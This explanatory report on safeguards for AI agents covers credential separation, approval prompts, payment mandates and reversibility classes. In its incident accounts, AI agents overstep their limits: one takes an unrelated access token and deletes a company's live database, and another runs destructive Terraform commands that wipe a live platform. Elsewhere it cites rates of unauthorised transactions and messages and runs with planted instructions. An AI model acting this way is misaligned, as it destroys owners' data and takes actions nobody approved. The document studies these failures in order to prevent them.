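On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software handles bookings for car rental companies. Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task on the test system when it had a problem with a login. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. When Crane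 asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, cautions that Crane relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. But Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that a call using the token deleted the volume immediately, and says that Railway later recovered all the data. As in the Replit case, work on a test system destroyed live data, but PocketOS had kept its test and live systems separate, and the deletion happened because a single credential worked on both.

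*База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test one, and backups recovered only part of the data.

### Separate credentials

The most direct remedy is to give the agent a login that can't change the live system, as Replit now does. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, `DATABASE_URL` points to the test database in the agent's sessions. The agent can read the live data through a read-only copy but cannot modify it.

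This works only if the agent can't find another login. Under an older Replit arrangement, copying an app also copied its database address, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit first introduced the separation for new apps. Replit did not shut down the old shared databases until 8 June 2026, nearly 11 months after Lemkin's loss. Users can also connect an app to a database that Replit doesn't manage, which Replit's restriction on its own live databases would not cover.

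PocketOS's token was supposed to manage web addresses. Crane says he had no idea it could also delete volumes, and complains that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab points out that Railway did offer tokens restricted to one project or to one environment within it, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. But none of the token levels he lists is limited to a kind of operation, so a token for the live environment could apparently still delete its data even if the user needed it only to change a web address.

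### Labels and conditional rules

A host could also look up a label on the target before deciding whether to ask for approval. In the PocketOS call, the volume appeared only as a code beginning `3d2c42fb`. If Cursor had shown Crane the raw command, he would have seen the word "delete" but not that the volume held his customers' bookings. A lookup could have added the names of the volume's environment and the service using it.

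Labels are reliable only if people maintain them. If a team launches an app on its former test database and nobody updates the label, every rule that relies on the label will treat customers' data as disposable. Names can also mislead. Replit warns that `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production` may appear in a project's command shell even when the shell uses the test database, because the setting describes Replit's own platform. A host that mistook this setting for a database label would ask for approval too often, which is safer than asking too rarely.

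Administrators can write access policies with conditions based on labels. For example, a policy could allow an agent to delete a volume labelled "test", refuse if the label is "live", and require a person's approval if there is no label. A policy that only refused deletions of volumes labelled "live" would let the agent delete any volume that someone had forgotten to label. If the hosting provider enforces the policy, it also applies to calls that bypass the host's usual tools, as the one at PocketOS did.

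The policy still has to cover every route and describe the right operation. Railway's dashboard delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, during which the user could cancel them, but its programming interface deleted volumes immediately. Railway added the same delay to the interface after the incident, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). A rule against deleting databases would also miss the renamed column in the table above, because the database remains and only the phone numbers are lost.

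### Previews of what would change

A preview lists the effects of a change before anyone applies it. When a Replit user publishes an app, the service flags changes to the live database that could remove data and waits for approval. The user can first try the app on a temporary copy of the live system with the changes applied. The preview protects the data only if the user reads it carefully. Replit warns that if the user doesn't confirm a rename when asked, the data in the old column is lost. An agent that can't touch the live database can therefore still cause data loss there by making a change to the test database that a person later approves without understanding.

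A preview can also be wrong. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Alexey Grigorev describes a February 2026 accident with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages. Grigorev had moved to a new computer without this file, so Terraform had no record of his existing systems, and the plan Claude Code generated with it was to build everything again. He noticed that the list was too long and stopped the work, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

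Claude Code began deleting the duplicates one at a time. Meanwhile Grigorev copied the old state file across, and the agent replaced the new one with it. He didn't notice the replacement. The agent then switched to `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform should remove what Terraform had made. Grigorev agreed and let it continue. The command would have removed the duplicates if the new state file had still been in place, but with the old one it removed his live course platform, including two and a half years of students' work. Amazon, his cloud provider, restored the database about 24 hours later.

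Terraform normally shows what it will destroy and waits for a "yes", but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval. Grigorev now reads each plan and runs the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's service, but acknowledges that anyone with the right access can turn it off. An agent with his full rights could turn it off during a cleanup.

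### Why access control doesn't replace the classes

A security engineer might object that these were ordinary failures of access control. If Replit and PocketOS had followed the long-standing advice to give each program only the rights it needs, nobody would have had to decide whether a particular call was destructive. Replit's main repair was to take away the agent's right to change live data rather than to make the agent better at judging when to ask.

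The objection is largely right about these cases. Approval prompts would have been a poor substitute for separate credentials, especially at PocketOS, where the prompt might have shown only a long code. An organisation should restrict an agent's credentials first and use approval for whatever they still allow.

Those rights can still do damage, because somebody must eventually apply a change to the live database. A login can only permit or forbid that change, whereas an approval rule can permit it once, after a person has seen the details. This is why Replit kept an approval step at publication.

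Access control also depends on decisions about consequences. Someone has to decide that changing suppliers' bank details and correcting their phone numbers belong in different classes before an administrator can bar the office assistant's login from the bank changes but allow the phone corrections.

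## Approval for sending and buying in ChatGPT agent

An agent that emails customers and places orders needs a login that can do both, so narrower credentials can't replace approval for these calls. OpenAI faced this problem with Operator, an agent it released in January 2025. Operator used websites through the screen, cursor and keyboard, much as a person does.

### Ask, watch or refuse

According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI graded tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result, and chose the safeguards for each based on its grade.

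| Safeguard | When it applied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Before an action that affects the outside world | Send an email, complete a purchase, delete a calendar event |
| Watch Mode | On sensitive sites, such as email services | Pause if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page |
| Refusal | For tasks OpenAI considered too risky | Make a bank transaction, buy or sell shares |

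*ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's instructions to the model from a copy that Johann Rehberger obtained. OpenAI required the model to get confirmation before "the final step of any task with external side effects", including purchases, messages and appointments, but told it not to ask before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart.

Operator's confirmations depended on the model, which OpenAI had trained to stop and ask. Watch Mode paused the session automatically when the user was away, so it still worked if the model failed to recognise a risky step. But it could not detect whether a user who was present was paying attention.

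### What the confirmation tests measured

OpenAI first ran Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. Operator made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: Operator emailed the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, twice removed email labels in bulk, and set a medication reminder for the wrong date. Only the email and the food order belong to the communicate and transact classes. The medication reminder could have done the most harm, even though it changed only the user's own data.

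OpenAI then tested confirmations on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it. This measure, called recall, does not count unnecessary confirmation requests.

OpenAI also estimated that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If confirmations were the only safeguard, users would have to notice about 98% of the mistakes presented to them, since 0.92 × 0.98 is roughly 0.90. The paid testers in Anthropic's coding experiment caught a far smaller share of dangerous commands, although a wrong recipient may be easier to spot.

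In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with research tools, a terminal and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the agent with two versions of Operator, one based on GPT-4o and one on o3.

| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before an action that needed confirmation | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
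| Asked before completing a financial transaction | Not reported | Not reported | 100.0% |
| Asked before sending a high-stakes message | Not reported | Not reported | 99.9% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |

OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many successes as failures. The near-perfect results for payments and important messages are more encouraging, but the card doesn't give the number of tasks they are based on. ChatGPT agent refused fewer of the high-stakes financial tasks than either version of Operator. If it attempted a transfer it should have refused, the confirmation step would presumably have been the next safeguard.

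### What replaced the two products

Both products have since closed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page directs users to ChatGPT Work, which handles longer tasks and has its own browser on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, this browser can keep working after the user closes their own computer. It pauses to ask in the chat before actions that are hard to reverse or create a financial, legal or other real-world commitment, such as confirming a booking or making a payment. Users had to stay for everything the agent did on a sensitive site under Watch Mode, but with the cloud browser they only have to respond at the consequential steps.

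The cloud browser asks separately for permission to visit a new website. Users can let ChatGPT approve sites that seem safe, or allow every site, but neither choice approves a purchase. OpenAI's help page doesn't say whether bank transfers are still off limits.

Connected apps, such as email and calendars, have their own settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four, though not every user or app has all of them:

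- Always ask
- Allow reading without asking
- Allow low-risk actions as well
- Allow all supported actions

Under the third setting, OpenAI decides which actions are low-risk. Its examples of actions that may need more review include sending an invitation, making a purchase and changing sharing settings, but also creating or editing a file. A user therefore can't tell from the setting alone which calls will trigger an approval prompt. ChatGPT may also deny a sensitive action instead of asking. For agents that companies build for their own staff, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes human approval as the default for write actions, but the agent's author can change that default.

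#### A newer test of the confirmation policy

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models caused unwanted outcomes in simulated workplaces, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user. OpenAI made the tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, but every task could be completed safely. The table compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

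| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The rate of unauthorised transactions exceeds the overall rate in every column except the one for Sol with the policy, presumably because OpenAI calculated each rate only over tasks where that outcome was possible. For Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions by about four fifths but unauthorised communications by only about a third. Payments may be easier for a model to recognise, since the policy requires approval for purchases but only for "certain communications". Astra did better than Sol even without the policy, and the policy made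 less difference to its results.

With the policy, both models still carried out some unauthorised transactions and communications but no destructive actions. The policy is only an instruction to the model, so a host could prevent some of the remaining failures by blocking unapproved payments itself.

### Why sending and paying need their own classes

A user can't withdraw a sent email or a placed order alone because someone else has received it, even though the email technically only adds a message to a mailbox and the order only adds a record to a shop's database. A buyer, for example, usually needs the shop or bank to cooperate to get the money back, whereas restoring a deleted file from a backup doesn't require anyone else's cooperation.

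Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes a simpler design, in which the agent asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. This avoids disputes about which class an action belongs to, but the office assistant from the first section would have to ask before each of its 40 daily record edits.

Communicate and transact also need separate rules from each other. The risk of a payment depends largely on its amount, which software can compare with a limit. But the risk of a message depends on who receives it and what it reveals, so even a one-line email can do harm if it goes to the wrong customer, and no number captures that risk.

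### Where drafting becomes sending

In many tasks, the user keeps control during preparation and loses it only at the final step. Asking for approval just before that step gives the user something complete to check and requires one prompt instead of several.

| Preparatory call | Usual class | What moves it into another class |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an email | Write | Sending it, or saving it where other people can read it |
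| Create a calendar entry | Write | Adding guests, if the calendar emails them an invitation |
| Add an item to a basket | Write | Placing the order |
| Fill in the form for a free trial | Write | Starting a trial that renews for a fee |

Filling in an online form can also share information before anyone presses "send", because some websites transmit text as a visitor types. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent mentions the risk that an agent might type personal information into a form when the user didn't expect to share it.

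The calendar tool is harder to label because one function makes both private entries and invitations. The host has to check who is on the guest list and whether the call will notify them. Deleting an entry may also email the guests a cancellation. The support ticket that divided the annotators of *CAREFUL-BENCH* is similarly hard to label, since a person may read it even though the call only creates a record.

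A rule based only on the amount charged today would miss commitments to pay later. For example, a subscription that is free for 14 days and then costs $30 a month belongs in the transact class, because the user has agreed to future payments unless they cancel. A free restaurant booking with a no-show fee belongs there too.

### What an approval request should show

In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator named the recipient of an email, summarised its purpose and asked whether to send it. The draft was visible in the browser. In another example, Operator offered to delete all the emails under one label without saying how many there were. A user could check the request to send fairly well but would have to look further to judge the deletion.

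For sending and buying, a request needs enough detail to expose the likely mistakes.

| Detail | What the user should see | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The full address or payee, and the account the agent is using | A message to the wrong Anna |
| Content | The whole message and its attachments, or the exact item and quantity | A confidential file, or the wrong size |
| Amount | The total with delivery and tax, and the payment method | An unexpected fee, or a charge to the company card |
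| Terms | Renewal dates and prices, and the rules for cancelling or returning | A trial that becomes a subscription |

OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout feature showed most of these details for purchases in ChatGPT. At its launch, buyers confirmed the order, shipping and payment details before completing a purchase, according to The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT*.

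The host should take these details from the call rather than from the model's summary, because a model that has misunderstood the task or followed a planted instruction may describe the call incorrectly. The approval should cover only the version of the call the user saw. If the price rises or the agent adds a recipient afterwards, the host should ask again.

### Signing for a purchase in advance

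An approval in a chat window doesn't prove to a shop or bank what the user agreed to. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide that proof. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes AP2 as an open protocol based on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user authorised. The signature lets other parties check who gave the authorisation and whether anyone has altered the record since.

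AP2 has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related shopping standard, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. Either type can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, authorising one specific purchase.

The documentation's example is a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers costing $199. Suppose the user wants the agent to buy them in size 9 as soon as they become available, for no more than $200.

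1. The agent prepares an open checkout mandate naming the shoes, the quantity and the shop, and an open payment mandate with the $200 limit.
2. A trusted surface, which is a screen that no language model controls, shows the conditions to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates.
3. The user leaves. When the shoes become available, the agent fills a basket and the shop returns a signed checkout for $199.
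4. The agent signs two closed mandates for that checkout and attaches the user's open ones. A hash, which is a fingerprint calculated from the checkout data, ties the mandates to this exact checkout.
5. The credential provider, the service that supplies the payment details, checks the payment conditions and issues a payment token.
6. The shop checks the item and quantity, then starts the payment. Its payment processor verifies that the authorisation matches the checkout.
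7. The processor and the shop send signed receipts.

If the shoes cost $210, the credential provider has to reject the payment, whatever reason the agent gives. These checks must run in ordinary code rather than in a language model. The open mandate also includes the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use the mandate. In the documentation's example, the mandate expires after one hour. When the user is present, they can skip the open mandates and approve the finished checkout.

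The mandates prove what the user approved, but the approval may still be unwise. The agent writes the conditions, so a user who skims them may sign something too broad. The conditions in version 0.2 cover shops, items, amounts, dates and repetition, but not return or cancellation terms. The example shop accepts returns for 30 days, but under these conditions the agent could also buy from a shop that accepts none. The signed records serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves the process for resolving disputes to others.

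### Standing permission or consent for each purchase

Asking about each purchase lets the user see the final price, item and terms. It fails when the user can't answer in time, as with concert tickets that sell out in minutes. Standing permission avoids the delay, but the user has to anticipate what could go wrong. The Android research is a reason for caution about standing permission, because people's first answer about an app often didn't match their later one. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance also blocked fewer of the agent's overreaching actions.

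Limits make a standing permission easier to accept because they cap the possible loss. AP2 lets a user set the range for each payment, the number of payments and a total budget. An agent that may spend up to $50 a month for 12 months can spend at most $600, and a budget of $300 would stop it after six payments of $50. Whoever enforces the budget must track earlier payments. However, the "Always allow" button that ChatGPT offers for some apps permits future actions without repeated prompts, and OpenAI's page mentions no spending limit for it.

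For most users, consent for each purchase seems the better default. Purchases are usually rare enough that approval fatigue is a smaller problem than for shell commands. The office assistant pays four invoices a day, so asking about each one takes little time. Standing permission with a low limit and an early expiry date suits repeated purchases from the same supplier, or a single urgent purchase.

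It is unclear how many people use either kind of AP2 mandate. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the protocol at launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and Etsy, but a firm can support it without using it. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, and the alliance's working groups will continue to develop it. The AP2 documentation includes code samples but no count of shops or completed purchases.

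Standing permission is harder to limit for messages. A host can restrict the recipients and the number of emails a day, but an email within those limits can still disclose one customer's bank details to another. An organisation could let the agent send fixed texts, such as appointment reminders, without asking, and require approval for anything the model writes itself.

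## Tools built so that their effects can be undone

Many approval rules are strict only because a mistake would be permanent. If a tool keeps the old version of whatever it changes, or waits before it sends anything, a host may be able to run it without asking for approval. This requires a precise definition of "can be undone", and *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes one for agents' tool calls.

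### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort calls by what it would take to recover from them. The examples come from their registry, which labels 536 tools on 20 MCP servers.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Run | Look up rows in a database |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Run, then notify the user | Save a new version of a project in Git, a version control program |
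| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leaves an acceptable result | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance | Create a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Close a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Never run without explicit permission | Run a query that changes a database |

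R1 has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user or agent must be able to restore it with their existing rights, and the change must not have been seen or acted on by anyone outside. An audit log that shows a customer's old phone number meets only the first requirement if an administrator has to restore the number.

A call's least recoverable effect determines its class. An unknown tool without trusted labels counts as R4. Sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message.

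An organisation can lower some tools to R1 by saving a copy of the affected data before each call. The organisation writes a recovery declaration that specifies what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. For the office assistant's "edit record" tool, the declaration might require keeping the customer's old record for 30 days. If the copy fails, the tool returns to its original class for that call. No declaration can lower the class of a disclosure. If a call both changes a file and makes a payment, saving the file doesn't justify lowering the payment's class.

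A program called a gate applies the classes. By default, it prompts the user before any call in R2, R3 or R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to the host's existing rules. The gate checks that someone has confirmed the copy, but it doesn't make the copy or test whether restoring it would work. Before each action runs, POLAR searches for a way to undo it.

### How the classes compare with MCP labels

Waghmare and Sufi converted MCP's labels into their classes and compared the results with the registry. Read-only tools became R0, and any other tools that interact with outside parties became R4. Of the rest, tools labeled destructive became R3 and those labeled non-destructive became R1. No combination of labels produces R2, because MCP has no label for compensation.

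The two sets of labels differed for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. For 61 of these, the difference would change whether the gate requires approval. Under MCP's labels, 20 tools that the registry puts in R2 or above would run without approval, and 41 that the registry puts in R0 or R1 would need approval.

These differences don't show which labels are right. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, and only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the registry's. He put 67 tools in a higher class and six in a lower one. The sample included all 31 tools rated R1 in the registry, but Sufi gave that rating to only two tools. Part of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. R1 is the only class in which a tool can change something without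 a prompt, so its boundary matters more than the others.

### Fewer prompts did not follow

Waghmare and Sufi applied the gate to 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to estimate how often it would prompt for approval. Of these runs, 1,209 were ordinary and 949 contained planted instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

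| Rule | Prompts in the ordinary runs | Attack actions that would trigger a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask before every write | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Use the reversibility classes and track what the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |
| The same, with backups of private files | 1,903 | 29 of 29 |

Using the classes produced nine more prompts than asking before every write. It also caught 11 more attack actions, but only because a web fetch was treated as a possible leak once the agent had read data, so they aren't evidence that judging reversibility stops attacks.

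Backups removed only one prompt from the ordinary runs. Of 59 calls that added text to a file, 15 met the conditions for a private backup, and 14 of those were in the attacked runs. A coding agent might benefit more because it spends much of its time editing files. Nobody reran the agents with the gate in place, so these figures don't show what users would have approved or how much harm the prompts would have prevented.

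### Testing whether undo works

The recovery tests are the strongest part of the study. Waghmare and Sufi carried out actions on invented files, projects and databases, then tried to reverse them.

| Action | Attempt to undo it | Simple case | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a text file | Put back the saved copy | Restored all four test files | Erased another person's later edit in all eight tests |
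| Save a version in Git | Step back one version | Restored the project | Lost the record of an unfinished merge; after a colleague had saved a later version, removed that one instead |
| Create a database table | Delete the table | Restored the database | Deleted a row that someone had added since |
| Close a tab with unsaved text | Reopen the closed tab | Recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox | Lost the text in Safari, and lost text from a rich text editor in all three browsers |

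The file tests show how restoring a file exactly can erase later work. Suppose an agent wrongly changes the payment terms in a contract at 9:00, and a colleague adds a paragraph at 9:30. If the user restores the 8:59 copy at 10:00, this removes both the agent's error and the colleague's paragraph. A check that compared the file with the saved copy would still pass, because the two match.

A three-way merge can sometimes undo an agent's edit without losing later edits. It compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, then removes only what the agent changed. This worked in all four tests where the later edit was in a separate paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

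The tests covered a few chosen situations, with changes made one after another, so they can't give a general success rate. They do show that a tool's class can depend on what happens after the call. Git's R1 label, for example, doesn't hold during an unfinished merge if the user relies on the documented undo command.

### Moving a tool to a lower class

Designers have several ways to make a tool's mistakes easier to correct.

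| Technique | How it works | When the protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Saves the old version before a change | When someone deletes the copy, or when restoring it would erase later work |
| Trash folder | Moves a deleted item instead of erasing it | When the trash empties |
| Delayed sending | Holds a message for a set time so that the user can cancel it | When the delay runs out |
| Staging | Collects a task's changes and messages, and releases them after a check | At release |

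Snapshots and trash folders let a user reverse a change that has already happened. The 48-hour delay that Railway added to volume deletions works similarly. Delayed sending and staging only postpone the effect, so an email still can't be undone once it is sent. They help if someone or something checks the email before then.

### Deleting a database in three parts

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds recovery into each tool that changes something, so that several agents can work on the same system at once. This sometimes requires reversing one agent's change and reapplying it in a different order. A tool has to prepare for recovery before it deletes anything, because afterwards the data is gone. Each tool therefore has three parts, called prepare, execute and reverse.

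Suppose an agent deletes a database called `foo`:

1. **Prepare.** Immediately before the deletion, the tool copies the database's structure and all its rows into a temporary folder.
2. **Execute.** The tool runs `DROP DATABASE foo`, which deletes the database.
3. **Reverse.** If CoAgent has to undo the deletion, it runs a script that recreates the structure and loads the saved rows.

The reverse script can restore only what the first step saved. If the copy leaves out the list of people allowed to use the database, those people will be locked out after the restoration. An order that arrives between the copy and the deletion is lost. Any software that depends on the database also fails until the restoration finishes.

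CoAgent clears the temporary folder once the agent's session commits and its changes become final. This suits Lyu and colleagues' purpose, but a user who notices a deletion the next morning has no copy to restore. An organisation that wanted to drop the approval prompt for deletions would have to keep the copies longer.

Some tools can't be built with a step that undoes their effects. CoAgent marks external mail and payments as unrecoverable, and holds those calls until every agent earlier in its fixed order has finished. It doesn't require a person to approve them.

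A separate model writes the tools, including their reverse scripts. In a test with 71 tasks in diagnosing and repairing cloud software, it built 25 tools. All 12 of the tools that changed something had a reverse script that could run. Agents using these tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents with an unrestricted shell. In another test, two agents worked at once on tasks that interfered with each other. They finished 1.4 times as fast as agents working in turn, with about 5% fewer correct results. Task completion and speed are only indirect evidence about recovery.

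### Holding effects until a task succeeds

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, group related calls into a transaction, a set of changes that should all take effect or all be cancelled. Their example is an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix treats each call according to its effect:

- **Reversible** calls, such as the reservations, run immediately. If the task fails, Atomix cancels them.
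- **Bufferable** calls, such as changes to local files, wait until the task succeeds.
- **Irreversible** calls, such as the email, also wait. The agent receives a reply that the email is in a queue, and Atomix discards it if the task fails.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have been sent, because a step had failed or the agent had abandoned the plan.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
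|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
| Restarting from a saved point | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques matched Atomix's zero unwanted emails but needed more code for each tool. The last row matters most for tiered approval, because Atomix relies on the class a developer assigned. When that class was wrong, Atomix sent more unwanted emails than a system that restarted from a saved point.

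Atomix's advantage in recovering from errors was less clear. When the researchers made 30% of calls fail in a simulated shop, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for restarting from a saved point and at most two for the other methods.

Atomix checks whether earlier work has finished, not whether an email is correct. If the agent books the correct hotel but addresses the confirmation email to the wrong customer, the task succeeds and the email goes out. Developers can add their own check before Atomix releases the email.

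*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes that check central. The system applies local changes to a private copy and holds messages in an outbox. When the task ends, it examines the changes and messages together, including which information the agent used to write each message. If the check fails, it discards the changes and blocks the messages.

In one example, an agent investigates a fault, reads a log containing a secret key and prepares a summary for colleagues. The summary could reveal the key, even though reading logs and notifying colleagues are both normal actions. An unprotected agent caused a forbidden effect in all 45 risky workflows tested. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of these, and Cordon stopped all 45. Cancelling local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and work could resume afterwards in all 15 checks.

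The comparison used adaptations of existing approaches rather than the commercial products, so it doesn't show how those products would perform. Cordon also can't recall a message after releasing it. Like an approval prompt, it therefore protects the user only if the decision to release the message is correct.

### Effects that recovery cannot reach

In the same paper as their census of MCP labels, Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways a workflow can leave the world in the wrong state even when its tools work as designed.

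| Problem | Example | What would help prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent pays an invoice twice | An ID that lets the payment service recognise a repeat |
| Missing effect | The agent completes an order, but the payment never happened | A reliable way to check the payment's status |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent refunds a payment that never happened | Checking the payment before refunding it |
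| Residue | A non-refundable flight survives a cancelled trip | Checking the full plan before buying |
| Premature effect | An offer letter goes out before a manager approves the hire | Holding the letter |
| Contaminated plan | Invitations name a room whose reservation the agent later cancels | Tracking which actions depend on the reservation |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible versions of a file | Controlling the order of changes |
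| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Keeping the offer private until it is final |

The flight example has a budget of €1,500. To save time, the agent books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel simultaneously, which takes the trip €100 over budget. It cancels the hotel, but the airline won't refund the flight. Both bookings and the cancellation worked, yet the user has lost €900 and has no trip. If both companies offered price quotes or temporary holds, the agent could have added up the cost before buying anything.

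If an agent sends a payment and the connection fails before a reply arrives, it can't tell whether the payment went through. If it pays again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment worked, the order may remain unpaid. A refund may return money that nobody sent. Waiting creates no new error, but it leaves the order unsettled. The agent can recover safely only if the payment service offers a status check or recognises repeated requests.

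The supplier's case is harder because no software controls the supplier. Once the supplier has bought materials for an order, withdrawing the offer doesn't undo the purchase. Holding the offer until the user is certain would prevent this, but a negotiating agent may need to send an offer to learn whether the supplier will accept.

Atomix, Cordon and CoAgent each address some of these problems, but Trofimov and Novikov found no system that covers all eight, and none that controls how outsiders react. A host also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions succeed or fail together if they involve separate services. Even if it holds a payment and a confirmation email until the end of the task, the payment can go through and the email can then fail.

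### Recovery in everyday use

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reviewed 50 systems for public evidence that recovery works outside experiments. Of these, 38 were agent products or general-purpose agent software and 12 were research systems. The review found 128 cases in which someone described using a recovery feature during real work, counting at most one case for each system and type of feature.

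| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Full recovery | 19 |
| Partial recovery | 54 |
| Failure | 45 |
| Unclear | 10 |

Undoing an agent's changes led to a full recovery in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved point did so in one of 27. In one case, a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved work. In another, Kilo Code reversed the main agent's edits but left those made by its helper agents.

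These figures aren't failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users was posts on GitHub's issue pages, where people mostly describe problems. People rarely file a bug report when an undo works, as Lemkin's database rollback at Replit did. AI agents also did the initial coding of the reports, though Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

None of the 38 products and general-purpose systems could compensate for an agent's effects on outside services. Research systems could, but the review found no public report of anyone relying on this in real work. The results for Atomix, Cordon and CoAgent therefore show what recovery can do in tests, but how well it would work in an ordinary office is still unknown.

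### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API and estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible, with emailing a customer as one example. If accurate, this estimate suggests that asking for approval before every irreversible call would interrupt few tasks.

The figure has several weaknesses. Claude classified each call in isolation, so it often couldn't know whether a backup existed or whether someone had already acted on the result. Some calls may have been simulations. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where repeated file edits add many reversible calls to the total. The data covers only one company's models, from late 2025 to early 2026.

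The share of irreversible calls could be much higher in other work. On the office assistant's invented day, 20 emails, four payments and two folder deletions make up 13% of the 200 calls, before counting shell commands. Even a low share can add up over a long task. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Real calls aren't independent, but the share of tasks that include an irreversible call can still be much higher than 0.8%.

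### When a lighter approval rule is justified

Waghmare and Sufi argue that the existence of an undo command is not enough to let an agent act alone. Their requirements, together with the failures above, suggest six conditions for dropping a prompt:

1. The tool saves everything it needs before the call, and doesn't run if saving fails.
2. The user can restore the earlier state without anyone else's help, and the agent can't delete the saved copy.
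3. The copy lasts longer than people usually take to notice a mistake.
4. Someone has tested the recovery under realistic conditions, including after a colleague has made later changes.
5. The call doesn't send a message, move money or reveal information to outsiders.
6. The harm that could occur before recovery is acceptable.

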